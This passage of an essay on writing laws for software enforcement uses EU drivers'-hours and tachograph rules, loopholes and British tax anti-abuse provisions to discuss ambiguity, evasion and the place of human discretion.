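The most extreme example comes from a rule for labelling each minute of a driver's time. Software labels the minute with its longest unbroken activity, or with the later one if two are equally long. The law calls for one time standard, but tachographs use another that differs from it by 27 seconds. Suppose a driver alternates 30 seconds of driving with 30 seconds of standing still for five hours. On a clock whose minutes begin when the vehicle starts moving, the two activities are equally long, so the software uses the later one and records five hours of rest. On a clock 27 seconds out, each minute contains 27 seconds of standing, 30 of driving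 and 3 of standing. Driving is now the longest activity, so the software records five hours of driving.

These schedules are artificial, and the project Jespersen and colleagues were working on was funded by a company that makes legal software for road transport, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Jespersen and colleagues propose that laws for automatic enforcement should have unambiguous wording, clearly defined concepts and no contradictions, and that an inspector should be able to judge a week without tracing back through an unlimited number of earlier weeks.

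Their rewriting of the daily limit meets the first of these aims. It replaces "however" with two plain conditions: driving time must never exceed ten hours in a day, and it may exceed nine hours at most twice a week. But their formula for the break rule limits only the time the vehicle moves between two 45-minute breaks, so it would also allow the nine hours in the cab. Formal logic removed the ambiguity but not the gap between the rule and its purpose. To find such gaps, drafters need to test the draft on strange schedules and ask whether they would accept the results.

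### Evasion and discretion

An exact limit shows people who want to evade a rule how far they can go. A haulage company could plan two-minute halts around the break rule, just as Apple designed its fee around the wording of an injunction. Jespersen and colleagues argue that legal texts should anticipate even far-fetched cases because taxpayers, for example, will use any loophole they find. That helps against known tricks, but nobody can foresee every new one.

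British tax law combines numbered steps, which software can carry out, with a general anti-abuse rule, which requires human judgment. Under this rule, introduced in 2013, the tax authority can cancel the benefit of an arrangement if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. This leaves some uncertainty for taxpayers with borderline arrangements.

The other complaint is that precision removes useful discretion. Engholm (1976), in *Logic and Laws*, points out that words such as "reasonable", "undue" and "good faith" let a court soften an otherwise harsh rule. Joosten and Montoya García add that software should not hold discretionary powers at all. They argue that if programmers turn officials' past decisions into fixed rules, the officials no longer consider each case.

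There is good reason to keep vague words where a person will apply them, but a coder needs further guidance because code requires something definite in their place. The law students who replaced "undue hardship" with something definite all made the test stricter. An author who wants a person to decide should therefore write that into the instruction, including who decides, when the program must stop and what the person may consider.

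The drivers' hours regulation does this in Article 12. Drivers may exceed the limits as far as necessary to reach a suitable stopping place, if they do not endanger road safety, and they must write down the reason. The software can still flag the extra driving, and an inspector can read the explanation and decide whether to accept it.
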